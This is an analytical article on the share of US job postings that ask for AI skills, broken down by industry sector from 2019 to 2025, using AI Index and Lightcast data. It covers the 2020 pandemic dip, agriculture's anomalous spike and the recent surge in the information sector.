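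The 1.7% and 1.9% match the simple averages of the 15 sector shares in the edition's chart. The shares add up to 25.18 for 2021 and 28.68 for 2022:

2021: 25.18 ÷ 15 = 1.68%

2022: 28.68 ÷ 15 = 1.91%

The highlight mentions agriculture as an exception, but leaving it out gives averages of 1.68% and 1.93%, which round to the same figures. A simple average gives every sector on the chart equal weight, however many jobs it posts, so it can differ from the AI share of all job postings nationally.

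The edition's official national figure, 2.05%, comes from its chart of countries, but it is too high to match the edition's state data. Only six states and Washington, D.C., had an AI share above 2.05% in 2022, and Texas (1.52%) and Florida (1.00%) were well below it. Dividing each state's AI postings by its AI share gives its total postings. Across all states, roughly 795,000 of 50 million postings were for AI jobs, or 1.6%, the same as the Atlanta Fed's figure for that year.

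Stanford HAI does not explain the gap. Lightcast maintains separate US and global datasets, so the country chart may use the global data and the state charts the US data. For 2022, 2.05% is therefore suitable for comparing the United States with other countries in the same chart, while 1.6% is probably the better benchmark for US states and sectors.

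## What happened to AI postings by industry in 2020 and 2021

US employers placed 300,999 AI postings in 2020, down from 325,724 in 2019, according to Stanford HAI's 2021 edition. Stanford HAI reports a drop of 8.2%, which is the difference divided by the 2020 count. Measured from 2019, the drop was 7.6%. The national AI share also fell, for the first time in six years.

The pandemic disrupted hiring across the economy. Job openings fell from 7.2 million in January 2020 to 4.6 million in April, according to *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Romero, Nicchitta and Donovan, 2022). Total employment fell by nearly 15% between February and April, and employment in leisure and hospitality fell by almost half.

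Information had the highest AI share in 2020, at 2.8%, followed by professional services at 2.5%. Agriculture was unexpectedly third at 2.1%, ahead of manufacturing at 1.8% and finance and insurance at 1.4%. The other 14 sectors on the chart were below 1%, including health care at 0.2% and accommodation and food services at 0.1%.

The published figures don't show clearly how each sector's share changed from 2019 to 2020. *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (2019) gave 2.3% for information, just over 2% for professional services, 1.3% for finance, 1.1% for manufacturing and 0.7% for management of companies. All five are lower than the 2020 figures, even though the national share fell in 2020, but Stanford HAI warns against comparing the two reports because Burning Glass added job sites that year. The 2021 edition charts each sector's history but prints values only for 2020, and its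 text gives a change only for agriculture. It also reports that the AI share fell in every skill cluster, so the decline was not limited to one technology.

Professional services again had the most AI job postings in 2019. CSET's *U.S. Demand for AI Related Talent*, which defines AI jobs much more broadly, ranked the information sector only fifth, with just under 150,000 postings.

### What the falling share implies about all postings

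AI postings fell 7.6% from 2019 to 2020. Their share of all postings also fell, so the total number of postings that Burning Glass recorded must have fallen by less than 7.6% or risen.

That is a surprisingly small drop for 2020. Emsi Burning Glass' *2020 Job Postings in Review* (2021) reports that new postings fell 32%, from 55.3 million to 37.8 million. Emsi compiled those counts from its own database while it was still a separate company from Burning Glass. If the Burning Glass total had also fallen by 32%, the same AI counts would have put the national AI share about 35% above its 2019 level, not below it.

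Official figures do not show which total is more accurate. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that openings recovered slowly after April and were 0.1% lower in December 2020 than in December 2019. A 32% fall over the whole year therefore looks too large, but the Bureau counts openings at the end of each month, not new advertisements over the year.

The added job sites may account for part of the gap. A site that Burning Glass first visited in 2020 would add postings to the 2020 count but not to the 2019 count, unless the firm also obtained the site's old postings. Stanford HAI does not mention whether the firm did. If it didn't, AI postings on the original sites fell by more than 7.6%.

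New sites could also have lowered the AI share without any change in what employers wanted. If a tenth of the 2020 postings came from new sites, and AI jobs were half as common there as on the old sites, the national AI share would be 5% lower than on the old sites alone. The actual decline was probably not much larger. If the total number of recorded postings had stayed level, the share would have fallen by 7.6%, or about 0.07 percentage points, to its published value of 0.8%.

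### Changes within industries and changes in the mix

The national AI share can fall because employers in some industries ask for AI skills less often, or because industries that seldom ask for them make up more of the country's postings. With w_i again standing for sector i's share of all postings and s_i for its AI share, the change in the national share S splits exactly into two sums:

ΔS = Σ (w̄_i × Δs_i) + Σ (s̄_i × Δw_i)

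Here Δ means the change between the two years and a bar means the average of the two. The first sum is the effect of changes within industries, and the second is the effect of changes in the mix.

Suppose a country has only offices and restaurants, and restaurants never ask for AI skills:

| | Postings, year 1 | AI postings, year 1 | Postings, year 2 | AI postings, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offices | 6,000 | 120 | 6,000 | 96 |
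| Restaurants | 4,000 | 0 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Whole country | 10,000 | 120 | 8,000 | 96 |

AI jobs made up 1.2% of postings nationally in both 2020 and 2021. Their share of office postings fell from 2.0% to 1.6%, but office postings rose from 60% to 75% of all postings, which offset the decline.

Within industries: 67.5% × (−0.4 points) = −0.27 points

Mix: 1.8% × (+0.15) = +0.27 points

Restaurants and hotels hardly ever ask for AI skills, so the collapse in their hiring in 2020 should have pushed up the AI share of US job postings. The share fell anyway, and its fall understates the decline in demand for AI skills at offices.

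Emsi's counts, which cover detailed industries that add up to the NAICS sectors, can be used to estimate the size of this effect. The last column below shows how much each sector's changing weight would have moved the national AI share if every sector had kept its 2020 AI share. A sector raises the national share if it has an above-average AI share and gains weight, or a below-average share and loses weight.

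| Sector | Change in postings, 2019–2020 | Share of all postings, 2019 | Share of all postings, 2020 | Effect on national AI share (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | −26% | 3.8% | 4.1% | +0.007 |
| Professional services | −34% | 11.9% | 11.5% | −0.007 |
| Manufacturing | −27% | 6.0% | 6.4% | +0.004 |
| Finance and insurance | −36% | 5.4% | 5.1% | −0.002 |
| Retail | −23% | 11.1% | 12.6% | −0.006 |
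| Health care and social assistance | −22% | 10.9% | 12.5% | −0.010 |
| Accommodation and food services | −40% | 5.8% | 5.1% | +0.005 |
| All other sectors | −35% | 45.0% | 42.6% | +0.016 |
| Whole economy | −32% | 100% | 100% | about +0.01 |

Cuts in hotel and restaurant postings had little effect on the AI share of all postings. Hotels cut their postings by 63%, but they had placed only about 1% of the national total. Restaurants and bars had placed more, but their 34% cut was close to the average for the economy. Hospitals, clinics and shops, which also have low AI shares, came to make up a larger share of all postings, and this more than offset the effect.

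These figures combine two databases. The AI Index did not publish a 2020 AI share for administrative support, so the calculation uses that sector's 2021 share. As one check on the combined data, multiplying each sector's 2020 weight by its AI share and adding the results gives a national AI share of 0.83%, close to the published 0.8%.

The official vacancy figures for December show a different pattern across individual sectors. Between December 2019 and December 2020, openings fell by 26.2% in information and 16.1% in accommodation and food services, but rose by 27.2% in manufacturing and 23.9% in professional and business services (a broader group that includes administrative support). The shifts in information and manufacturing again had tiny, partly offsetting effects on the national AI share. Information's share of all openings shrank from 2.4% to 1.8%, enough to lower the AI share by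 about 0.01 percentage points, and manufacturing's grew from 5.8% to 7.4%, enough to raise it by about 0.02 points.

A change in the mix of sectors therefore can't explain the fall in the national AI share. The remaining possible explanations are the added job sites and a decline within sectors. A shift between narrower industries could still cause such a decline, but in two of the sectors that matter most, Emsi's counts show that postings shifted toward employers who often ask for AI skills. In information, the publishing industries, which include software publishers, cut postings by 19%, compared with 32% in telecommunications and 65% in film and sound recording. In manufacturing, makers of computers and electronic products cut theirs by 22%, less than the sector as a whole.

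### Why AI postings fell

Stanford HAI suggests two possible causes for the fall in AI's share of job postings: the pandemic and a relatively mature US market for AI workers. A general collapse in hiring during the pandemic would lower the number of AI postings but not their share, so employers must also have cut AI hiring more than other hiring in the same industry.

There is some evidence that employers cut postings for highly skilled jobs more sharply than for low-skilled ones early in the pandemic, though it covers highly skilled jobs in general rather than AI jobs specifically. Campello, Kankanhalli and Muthukrishnan (2020), in *Corporate Hiring under COVID-19*, studied LinkUp postings by 26,414 US employers from January 2017 to early May 2020. They sorted jobs into five levels of required preparation and compared the top level, which includes physicians, lawyers and statisticians, with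 the bottom one. In the first nine weeks of the pandemic, the ratio of new high-skill to low-skill postings at the same employer fell by five percentage points, about a sixth of its usual level. The result held when they counted the top two levels as high-skill and the bottom two as low-skill.

That pattern would lower the AI share within an industry, because few AI jobs are low-skill. But the study did not identify AI jobs, and it covers only the first weeks of the crisis. LinkedIn postings from that spring suggest that employers were protecting AI jobs. HR Dive reported that US postings for AI and machine-learning jobs on LinkedIn grew 14% year on year between January 6 and March 15, and 4.6% over the following ten weeks. Relative to the trend in all LinkedIn postings, they grew 8.3% in those ten weeks.

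Other data suggest that the weakness came later. Quartz reported that technology postings on the job site Indeed fell less than postings overall after the first lockdowns but recovered more slowly. Postings for data scientists eventually fell more than twice as far as postings in general. If AI jobs followed the same course, their share could have risen in spring and still fallen over the full year. Companies short of money may have filled urgent vacancies first and postponed longer-term projects, though none of these sources tests that directly.

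#### Cuts by large technology companies

The biggest technology companies also advertised fewer jobs. Business of Business compared job listings in January 2020 with those in early autumn and found declines of 42% at Facebook, 33% at Netflix, nearly 31% at Apple, 27% at Google and 12.6% at Amazon. These figures cover all listings, most of them unrelated to AI. If a company cuts AI listings and other listings by the same percentage, the AI share of its own listings doesn't change.

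The listings for software engineers are more informative. Amazon's fell by 36.5%, much more than its listings as a whole, so Amazon probably asked for AI skills in a smaller proportion of its advertisements. (Under Lightcast's current classification, that would lower the AI share of retail, not information.) Google's listings for software engineers rose by 27% while its total fell. These numbers are also small compared with the national decline. Google's total fell by about 1,000 listings, while the country lost almost 25,000 AI postings over the year. The two counts are not strictly comparable, because Google's is a snapshot and the national one is an annual total.

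Small companies cut job postings more than large ones. In Campello and colleagues' data, active postings fell by more than 50% at small listed companies and by 30–40% at large ones. Data scientist postings on Indeed were down 51% from a year earlier outside the main technology hubs and 37% within them. The Next Web quoted François Chollet, the Google engineer who created Keras, as saying in August 2020 that many smaller companies had found that deep learning wasn't essential and cut it. VentureBeat (2020) reported layoffs at several AI start-ups, including DataRobot and Zoox.

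Large, research-intensive companies ask for AI skills more often than small ones, so a general cut in hiring by small companies would have raised the AI share of postings. Chollet's account can explain a fall in that share only if small companies cut AI jobs disproportionately, and his evidence was an impression supported by LinkedIn postings for deep-learning jobs. Still, the available data give little reason to blame the technology giants in particular.

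#### A maturing market

Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist on the AI Index steering committee, called the US slowdown surprising. In Stanford HAI's *How Has COVID Affected the AI Economy?* (2021), he hypothesized that hiring for a new technology follows an S-curve, which starts slowly, accelerates and then levels off. He argued that the United States was further along the curve than most countries and had less room to grow.

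An S-curve can explain slower growth, but not a fall. It also fits poorly with the AI share continuing to rise in the five other countries in the data, including Singapore, where the share was already three times as high as in the United States. The strongest evidence against the hypothesis is that AI postings rebounded in 2021 and the information sector's AI share has since passed 13%, so the US market was nowhere near its ceiling in 2020.

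#### Rising AI hiring in the same year

Companies continued to hire AI workers and invest in AI in 2020. The rate at which LinkedIn members with AI skills or AI occupations started new jobs continued to grow that year in all 14 countries that Stanford HAI examined. In the US, it was 2.1 times its 2016 average. In a June 2020 McKinsey survey, half the respondents said the pandemic had not affected their investment in AI, 27% had increased it, and fewer than a quarter had reduced it. The research firm IDC expected the number of AI jobs worldwide to grow by 11% to 16% in 2020, according to VentureBeat.

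AI hiring can rise while AI postings fall, because employers can hire through personal contacts or fill jobs advertised the year before. In the wider economy, the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 4.4% more hires in 2020 than in 2019, even though openings collapsed in the spring. Hotels and restaurants made 7.3% more hires because they took back many of the workers they had laid off, and the bureau counts a return after more than seven days as a new hire. Few AI specialists are likely to have been laid off and rehired in this way, and hires in the information sector fell by 13.8%. LinkedIn's figures show that AI workers were still finding jobs, but they don't show that the decline in AI postings was an error.

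The AI share most likely fell because employers postponed some AI recruitment during the pandemic, though the added job sites may have exaggerated the fall. A temporary delay would also fit what happened next.

### The recovery in 2021

The national AI share rose from 0.8% in 2020 to 0.90% in 2021. The state counts in Stanford HAI's 2022 edition add up to about 404,000 AI postings for 2021, 34% more than in 2020 and 24% more than in 2019.

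Other hiring also recovered strongly. Romero and colleagues report 10.9 million job openings in December 2021, up from 7.2 million just before the pandemic. The AI share rose because AI postings grew faster than other postings. The 404,000 AI postings made up 0.90% of all postings, so the total was about 45 million, 12% to 27% more than in 2020. The range is wide because Stanford HAI rounded the 2020 share to one decimal place.

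Growth was somewhat slower in California, the state with the most AI postings. Its count rose by 26%, from 63,433 to 80,238, while the count in Texas rose by 51%, from 22,539 to 34,021.

These comparisons span two editions, which may not be fully comparable. The definitions probably changed little, since both editions list nearly the same AI skills and describe a collection of over 45,000 websites. But Burning Glass put its coverage at over 85% of labour demand in the 2021 edition and over 95% in the 2022 edition. Better coverage could account for some of the growth in the number of postings. It would affect the AI share less, since both AI postings and other postings would increase.

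Hatton, writing for Lightcast, called the change in the US rate a "slight uptick". The Atlanta Fed's later series shows 1.5% in both 2019 and 2021, which also suggests a return to the earlier level rather than a boom.

The table gives the AI shares of the 14 sectors that appear in both editions. It shows the direction of change instead of an exact difference because the 2020 figures have only one decimal place. All figures are as first published, before those for 2021 were revised.

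| Sector | AI share, 2020 | AI share, 2021 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 2.8% | 3.30% | Up |
| Professional services | 2.5% | 2.59% | Up |
| Manufacturing | 1.8% | 2.02% | Up |
| Finance and insurance | 1.4% | 1.81% | Up |
| Agriculture | 2.1% | 0.95% | Down |
| Public administration | 0.9% | 0.95% | Little changed |
| Educational services | 0.8% | 0.84% | Little changed |
| Utilities | 0.6% | 0.78% | Up |
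| Mining, quarrying, and oil and gas | 0.8% | 0.69% | Down |
| Management of companies | 0.8% | 0.67% | Down |
| Wholesale trade | 0.7% | 0.63% | Down |
| Retail trade | 0.4% | 0.54% | Up |
| Real estate | 0.5% | 0.40% | Down |
| Transportation and warehousing | 0.2% | 0.33% | Up |

Among the four leading sectors, information's share rose the most, by about half a percentage point. Finance's share grew fastest in relative terms, by more than a quarter. Professional services gained only about a tenth of a point.

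The within-industry part of the formula measures how much the change in each sector's AI share added to the national share. With Emsi's 2020 weights, information and finance each added about 0.02 points. Retail added almost as much, although its AI share rose by only about 0.14 points, because retailers placed one in eight postings. Manufacturing, transportation and professional services each added about 0.01 points. The changes in the 14 sectors add up to roughly 0.09 points, close to the published rise in the national share. The recovery was therefore fairly broad, and the information sector accounted for less than a quarter of it.

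The AI share of job postings fell in five sectors, against the trend in the rest. Agriculture lost more than half its AI share, reversing its jump the year before. The declines in mining, management of companies, wholesale trade and real estate were about a tenth of a percentage point or less. They were too large to come from rounding alone, but they may mean very little. Emsi counted only about 55,000 mining postings in 2020, so a drop in the sector's AI share from 0.8% to 0.69% amounts to around 60 postings over the year.

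## Agriculture's rise to third place and its fall

The share of US agricultural job postings that asked for AI skills nearly doubled in 2020, while the share across all US postings fell to 0.8%. Stanford HAI's 2021 AI Index put agriculture at 2.1%, up almost one percentage point in a year, which implies 1.1% or 1.2% for 2019. Agricultural employers therefore asked for AI skills at about 2.6 times the national rate in 2020. In 2021 they asked about as often as US employers in general, and by 2025 only half as often.

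| Year | Edition | Agriculture's AI share | Rank among charted sectors | National AI share | Multiple of national share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2021 | 2.1% | 3rd of 19 | 0.8% | 2.6 |
| 2021 | 2022 | 0.95% | 5th of 15 (tied) | 0.90% | 1.1 |
| 2021 | 2023 | 1.66% | 5th of 15 | – | – |
| 2022 | 2023 | 1.64% | 5th of 15 | 2.05% | 0.8 |
| 2023 | 2025 | 0.87% | 10th of 15 | 1.4% | 0.6 |
| 2024 | 2025 | 1.07% | 13th of 15 | 1.79% | 0.6 |
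| 2024 | 2026 | 0.99% | 13th of 15 | – | – |
| 2025 | 2026 | 1.32% | 13th of 15 | 2.56% | 0.5 |

The multiple for 2022 is probably too low. Against the 1.6% that the state data imply for that year, agriculture was almost exactly average.

Agriculture's AI share dropped suddenly between 2020 and 2021, when no other sector's share moved by more than about half a percentage point. After 2022, agriculture fell behind other sectors mostly because their shares grew faster. Its own share rose in both later comparisons where the two figures come from the same edition, from 0.87% to 1.07% and from 0.99% to 1.32%.

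Agriculture's figure fell again, by 47%, from 1.64% in 2022 to 0.87% in 2023, but the two figures come from editions with no year in common. Most sectors changed little between the same editions, with a median fall of 3% to 4% among the other 14, but retail's figure fell by 55%. Either employers in agriculture and retail cut back, or Lightcast's revisions affected those two sectors unusually strongly. It's impossible to tell which from the published figures.

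### How few postings make a percentage point

If agricultural employers placed 50,000 postings in a year and 550 of them asked for an AI skill, the AI share would be 1.1%. Another 500 AI postings the next year would raise the share to 2.1% (1,050 ÷ 50,000) if the total stayed the same, or to 2.08% (1,050 ÷ 50,500) if the total grew by 500. Either way, 500 postings would reproduce the 2020 jump. In professional services, which had more than four million postings that year by Emsi's count, the same 500 would raise the AI share by about 0.01 percentage points.

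Stanford HAI reports agriculture's AI share but not the number of postings behind it, so the sector's size has to be guessed from other counts. Purdue University's *Agriculture Job Market Report* (2024) gives about 1,476 new agricultural openings a month, or some 17,700 a year. It has no figure for 2020 and doesn't follow the NAICS sector. Its largest groups are business administration, engineering, sales, lending and finance, and agronomy, but NAICS would count a bank's opening for a farm-loan officer under finance. Mining, also a small sector, is another rough guide, with about 55,000 postings in Emsi's count for 2020.

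| Assumed postings in agriculture, 2020 | AI postings at a 2.1% share | Postings equal to one percentage point | Share of all US AI postings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17,700 | 370 | 177 | 0.1% |
| 50,000 | 1,050 | 500 | 0.3% |
| 100,000 | 2,100 | 1,000 | 0.7% |

Even at the largest of these sizes, the sector that ranked third by AI share had less than 1% of the country's AI postings. The smallest changes in the sector's AI share are even less meaningful. Stanford HAI's 2023 edition identifies agriculture as the only sector where demand for AI skills did not grow in 2022. Its share fell by 0.02 percentage points, which would be ten postings in a sector with 50,000.

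Small size alone doesn't produce a jump of a whole point, though. If each of 50,000 postings had an independent 1.1% chance of asking for an AI skill, the standard deviation of the AI share would be

√(0.011 × 0.989 ÷ 50,000) = 0.05 percentage points

With 17,700 postings, the standard deviation would be 0.08 points. A rise of nearly one point is far larger than chance would explain with either number of postings. But a company that needs AI workers often places many advertisements at once. If AI postings arrived in blocks of 100, each from a different employer, the standard deviation for 50,000 postings would be ten times as large, at almost half a point, and a swing of one point between two years would be unremarkable.

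A single large company that recruits in many places could feasibly account for 500 postings in a year. Under Lightcast's 60-day rule, a continuous advertisement counts as about six postings a year, so an employer would need to advertise around 84 combinations of job title and location year-round to reach 500. That is a lot for a farm. Five employers could reach the same total with about 17 combinations each.

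### A fall in ordinary farm postings

The AI share also rises if employers advertise fewer non-AI jobs. If the number of AI postings had stayed constant, total agricultural postings would have had to fall by 43% to 48% in 2020 to raise the share to 2.1%, then more than double in 2021 to lower it to 0.95%.

The available evidence suggests a smaller swing. Johnson (2022), in *Farm Futures*, reports that postings on one agricultural job board rose by nearly 30% in 2021. If postings across the whole sector rose by 30% and its AI postings stayed level, the AI share would have fallen from 2.1% to 1.6%. For the share to reach 0.95%, the sector's AI postings would also have had to fall by about 41%, in a year when AI postings rose by 34% nationally.

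The same number allows a rough estimate for 2020. If the growth in 2021 only made up for the pandemic, postings had fallen by about 23% the year before, enough to raise the AI share from around 1.15% to 1.5%, a little over a third of the jump. One job board is weak evidence, and its customers may differ from the employers in the NAICS sector, but its figures would have to be badly unrepresentative for changes in ordinary postings to explain the whole rise and fall.

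Many farms are small businesses that find workers by word of mouth, so missing postings probably inflate agriculture's AI share, as they do retail's. This error is hard to check because the official vacancy survey that Lightcast uses to test its coverage excludes farms. But poor coverage mainly inflates the AI share every year, so it would explain a one-year spike only if coverage worsened in 2020 and recovered in 2021.

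The job sites that Burning Glass added in 2020 don't explain the rise and fall well either. They could have brought in new agricultural employers that year, but unless the firm later dropped those sites, the new employers' postings should have kept the share high in 2021.

### Demand for mapping and monitoring

Farmers and foresters can use AI skills. The skills list in the 2021 edition includes remote sensing (measuring land or water from aircraft and satellites), lidar (measuring distances with laser pulses), image processing and machine vision. An advertisement for a forester who estimates timber volumes from laser scans could therefore count as an AI posting, as could one for an agronomist who looks for diseased crops in aerial photographs.

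Hatton described the sector's past AI work as mapping natural resources, which supports this reading. He also reported a "notable decrease" in the sector in 2021, while most other sectors held steady, but gave no counts or explanation.

That decrease is the main difficulty for the idea of a lasting boom. Forests still needed mapping in 2021, and employers nationally were asking for AI skills more often. A change in the skills list is an unlikely cause, because Stanford HAI's 2022 edition prints the same skills as the year before, including lidar and remote sensing. (Both printed lists omit the autonomous driving cluster, which the charts include, so a change there is possible.)

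Later editions should have captured more of agriculture's demand for AI workers. The 2023 edition added "unmanned aerial systems" (drones), image analysis and image sensors to its list of AI skills. The revision raised agriculture's figure for 2021 by 75%, which fits a sector with a lot of mapping and drone work, though two of the other 14 sectors, administrative support and transportation, had larger increases. The list has grown since, but Stanford HAI's 2026 edition puts AI's share of agricultural postings at only 1.32% for 2025. If 2020 had been the start of wide adoption, a longer list and five more years of AI progress should have pushed the share well above 2.1%.

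A temporary burst of real demand remains possible. For example, a timber company might recruit a large team for one survey of its land and need few new people the following year.

### Which employers count as agriculture

Much of the hiring for AI in farming falls under other sectors. Companies that build crop-spraying drones or tractors count as manufacturers, and those that publish farm-management software are in the information sector. The NAICS agriculture sector also excludes agricultural research, such as experimental farms, and government offices that administer forest and wildlife programmes.

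A surge of hiring at agricultural technology companies in 2020 would therefore have raised the AI shares of manufacturing, information and professional services, but barely changed agriculture's. Some of the work Hatton described also falls outside the sector. A timber company that hires its own mapping specialists counts as agriculture, but a surveying firm hired to map the same forest counts as professional services.

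That boundary is easy to get wrong. Lightcast's staff might classify a mapping firm as forestry because its website is full of forests and crops. One misclassified company with several hundred postings could raise agriculture's AI share by a percentage point, though it would barely affect the share in a sector with millions of postings. If the company's code were then corrected, it could drop out of the agriculture figures in the next edition.

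A wrong code could explain the fall more easily than the rise. The figures for 2019 and 2020 come from the same edition, so if Burning Glass applied one code to a company's whole history, the company must also have advertised more AI jobs in 2020. The figures that show the fall come from two editions, and Burning Glass merged with Emsi between them. Combining the two databases could have led to revised employer codes, but the appendices to the two editions describe no such revision.

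Most likely, a small number of employers placed an unusual number of AI postings in 2020, and a drop in ordinary postings made their effect look larger. These employers may have been forestry or farming companies with a short-lived need, or technology companies misclassified as agricultural. Identifying the employers behind the sector's AI postings from 2019 to 2021 would probably settle the question, since there are only a few hundred postings to read.

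## How quickly industry shares have changed since 2021

The AI share of job postings in the US information sector roughly tripled between 2021 and 2025. In most sectors, the AI share rose in 2022, fell in 2023, and grew quickly in 2024 and 2025. The table shows the relative change in each sector's share, with each pair of years taken from a single edition of the AI Index. The last column multiplies the four changes together, so that Lightcast's revisions between editions are not counted as growth.

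| Sector | 2021–22 | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 | 2025 share as a multiple of 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | +9% | −4% | +80% | +69% | 3.2 |
| Real estate | +37% | −26% | +42% | +93% | 2.8 |
| Public administration | +35% | +89% | −27% | +42% | 2.6 |
| Utilities | +15% | −2% | +55% | +44% | 2.5 |
| Wholesale trade | +20% | −21% | +43% | +83% | 2.5 |
| Management of companies | +27% | −21% | +14% | +102% | 2.3 |
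| Retail trade | +56% | −55% | +102% | +60% | 2.3 |
| Finance and insurance | +13% | −12% | +16% | +63% | 1.9 |
| Professional services | +5% | −10% | +31% | +47% | 1.8 |
| Transportation and warehousing | +14% | −26% | +36% | +55% | 1.8 |
| Manufacturing | +14% | −19% | +30% | +39% | 1.7 |
| Educational services | +9% | +6% | +15% | +19% | 1.6 |
| Mining, quarrying, and oil and gas | +19% | −33% | +68% | +8% | 1.4 |
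| Administrative support | +4% | −23% | +16% | +31% | 1.2 |
| Agriculture | −1% | −45% | +22% | +33% | 0.9 |

Each step in the calculation has its own error, so the difference between 2.5 and 2.3 means little. The difference between information and the other three traditional leaders (finance, professional services and manufacturing) is much larger. AI shares also grew faster in several sectors that started with low shares than in those three.

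### The rise in 2022

Sectors with low AI shares made some of the largest gains in 2022. In Stanford HAI's 2023 edition, retail's share rose from 0.82% to 1.28%, and information's rose by about the same amount, from 4.85% to 5.30%. In relative terms, the median sector's share grew by 14%, compared with 9% for information and 5% for professional services. Lightcast counts Amazon as a retailer, so retail's gain may reflect Amazon's recruiting more than a change among retailers in general.

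Indeed Hiring Lab (2024), the research arm of the job site Indeed, found that the AI share of the site's postings peaked at 3.3% in March 2022 and fell to 1.64% in June 2023. Indeed calculates this share from keywords such as "machine learning" and "data science". Annual figures don't show this turning point, because the average for 2022 could still exceed that for 2021 even though AI hiring was weakening for most of the year.

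### Why AI shares fell in 2023

The national AI share of job postings fell from 2.0% in 2022 to 1.6% in 2023, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), and the share fell in 13 of the 15 sectors on the chart. Retail's share fell by more than half, from 1.06% to 0.48%, while the information sector's fell only slightly, from 4.81% to 4.63%.

The sharp drops in retail and agriculture did not come from revisions between editions, because this edition reports both years and shows each sector's share falling by about half.

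According to Lightcast, this happened because several of the largest AI employers, including Amazon, Deloitte, Capital One, Randstad and Elevance Health, advertised fewer jobs of all kinds. Amazon's postings also included a larger share of delivery drivers, packagers and mailroom workers than in 2022, and a smaller share of software developers and data scientists.

These changes affect an AI share in different ways. Suppose a large retailer places 100,000 of its sector's million postings and asks for AI skills in 8% of them, while other retailers ask for them in 0.3%:

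| | All retail postings | AI postings | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1,000,000 | 10,700 | 1.07% |
| If the large retailer halves all its postings | 950,000 | 6,700 | 0.71% |
| If it instead adds 100,000 delivery and warehouse postings | 1,100,000 | 10,700 | 0.97% |

If the retailer halves its postings, the sector's AI share falls by a third, even though the company seeks AI skills in the same proportion of its postings as before. The share also falls if the retailer adds delivery and warehouse jobs, even though no employer is advertising for fewer AI workers.

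Retailers almost certainly posted fewer AI jobs too, because extra warehouse jobs can't explain the whole fall in retail's AI share. If the number of AI postings had stayed constant, total retail postings would have had to grow 2.2-fold to lower the share from 1.06% to 0.48%, and there is no sign of growth on that scale in 2023.

Lightcast's list of employers explains the declines in some sectors better than in others. Amazon counts as retail, and Randstad, a staffing company, would normally count as administrative support, where the AI share fell by 23%. Deloitte belongs to professional services, and Capital One and the health insurer Elevance belong to finance and insurance. None of the five is an information company, which is consistent with that sector's small decline. But the list doesn't explain the declines of 33% in mining, 26% in real estate and 19% in manufacturing. Lightcast calls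 the list "one potential explanation" and has not published the employers' posting counts.

Public administration's share, by contrast, rose 89%, from 0.79% to 1.49%. This rise is hard to interpret because the previous edition gave the sector's 2022 share as 1.32%. From that starting point, the rise would have been only 13%.

Indeed's data point to a wider slump in technology hiring. Indeed groups postings by occupation, so a programming job at a bank counts under software development, not finance. Between March 2022 and February 2024, postings fell by 67% in software development and by 58% in mathematics, the two groups that mention AI most often. As these jobs became a smaller part of all postings, the overall AI share fell.

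The recovery that began in mid-2023 came from a change within those occupations. From June 2023 to February 2024, the AI share of software development postings rose from 19% to 22%, while total postings in that group fell by 11%. The number of AI postings therefore grew by only about 3% (0.89 × 22 ÷ 19 = 1.03). The group's AI share rose mostly because employers advertised fewer other software jobs.

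AI postings rose by 68% between the last quarter of 2022 and the last quarter of 2024, from 29,509 to 49,577, while all postings fell by 17%, according to the University of Maryland. The AI share therefore doubled (1.68 ÷ 0.83 = 2.02), but would have risen by only 68% if total postings had held steady. Employers in finance and insurance posted 62% more AI jobs but 33% fewer information technology jobs.

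### Growth in points and in relative terms

The national AI share rose from 1.4% in 2023 to 1.8% in 2024, according to Kariuki. Retail's share doubled from 0.57% to 1.16%, reversing its fall the year before. The information sector's share rose 4.1 percentage points, from 5.19% to 9.33%, while no other sector gained more than 1.3 points. Public administration was the only sector on the chart whose share fell.

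In 2025, the AI share rose in all 15 sectors. Which sector changed fastest depends on the measure:

| Sector | AI share, 2024 | AI share, 2025 | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 7.82% | 13.22% | 5.40 | 69% |
| Professional services | 4.41% | 6.49% | 2.08 | 47% |
| Finance and insurance | 3.27% | 5.33% | 2.06 | 63% |
| Management of companies | 1.62% | 3.28% | 1.66 | 102% |
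| Real estate | 1.08% | 2.08% | 1.00 | 93% |
| Wholesale trade | 1.06% | 1.93% | 0.87 | 83% |

The information sector's share rose the most in percentage points. The share for management of companies, which consists of holding companies and corporate head offices, grew fastest in relative terms, followed by real estate and wholesale trade. All three started with small shares. Real estate's share nearly doubled, but that meant only one more AI posting in every 100, compared with more than five in information.

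The gain in percentage points is more useful to a job seeker because it is the number of additional AI openings per 100 advertisements. The relative gain is better for detecting early change in a sector where AI jobs are still rare, but it is easier to inflate because a few large employers can double a small share.

AI's share of US job postings grew unusually fast in 2025. The number of AI postings rose by about 472,000, or 66%, according to PwC. PwC's figures for groups of occupations add up to 36.4 million postings in 2024 and 40.9 million in 2025, so total postings rose by 12% and the AI share by about 48% (1.66 ÷ 1.12). CBS News' *Job listings looking for people with AI skills are rising fast* cites a Brookings Institution report, also using Lightcast data, in which AI postings grew by an average of 29% a year over 15 years and all postings by 11%. Those rates imply that the AI share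 grew by about 16% a year, much more slowly than in 2025. Brookings reports that AI postings grew by over 100% in the latest year, more than PwC's 66%, but its figure may cover a different 12 months.

PwC's total postings rose in 2025, while Indeed's index fell by 5.2% (Indeed Hiring Lab, 2026). Lightcast expanded its coverage in June 2025, which could account for some of PwC's increase. But a shrinking total can't explain most of the rise in the information sector's AI share. If the number of AI postings had stayed constant, the sector's total would have had to fall by 41% to raise the share by 69%.

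### Is AI hiring spreading or concentrating?

One test is to divide the information sector's AI share by the national share. If the ratio rises, the information sector is moving further ahead of the national share in relative terms. Both figures for each year in the table come from the same edition.

| Year | Edition | Information | National share as published | Ratio | National share implied by state data | Ratio |
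|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2021 | 2.8% | 0.8% | 3.5 | – | – |
| 2021 | 2022 | 3.30% | 0.90% | 3.7 | – | – |
| 2022 | 2023 | 5.30% | 2.05% | 2.6 | 1.6% | 3.3 |
| 2023 | 2024 | 4.63% | 1.62% | 2.9 | 1.2% | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 2025 | 9.33% | 1.79% | 5.2 | 1.8% | 5.2 |
| 2025 | 2026 | 13.22% | 2.56% | 5.2 | 2.5% | 5.4 |

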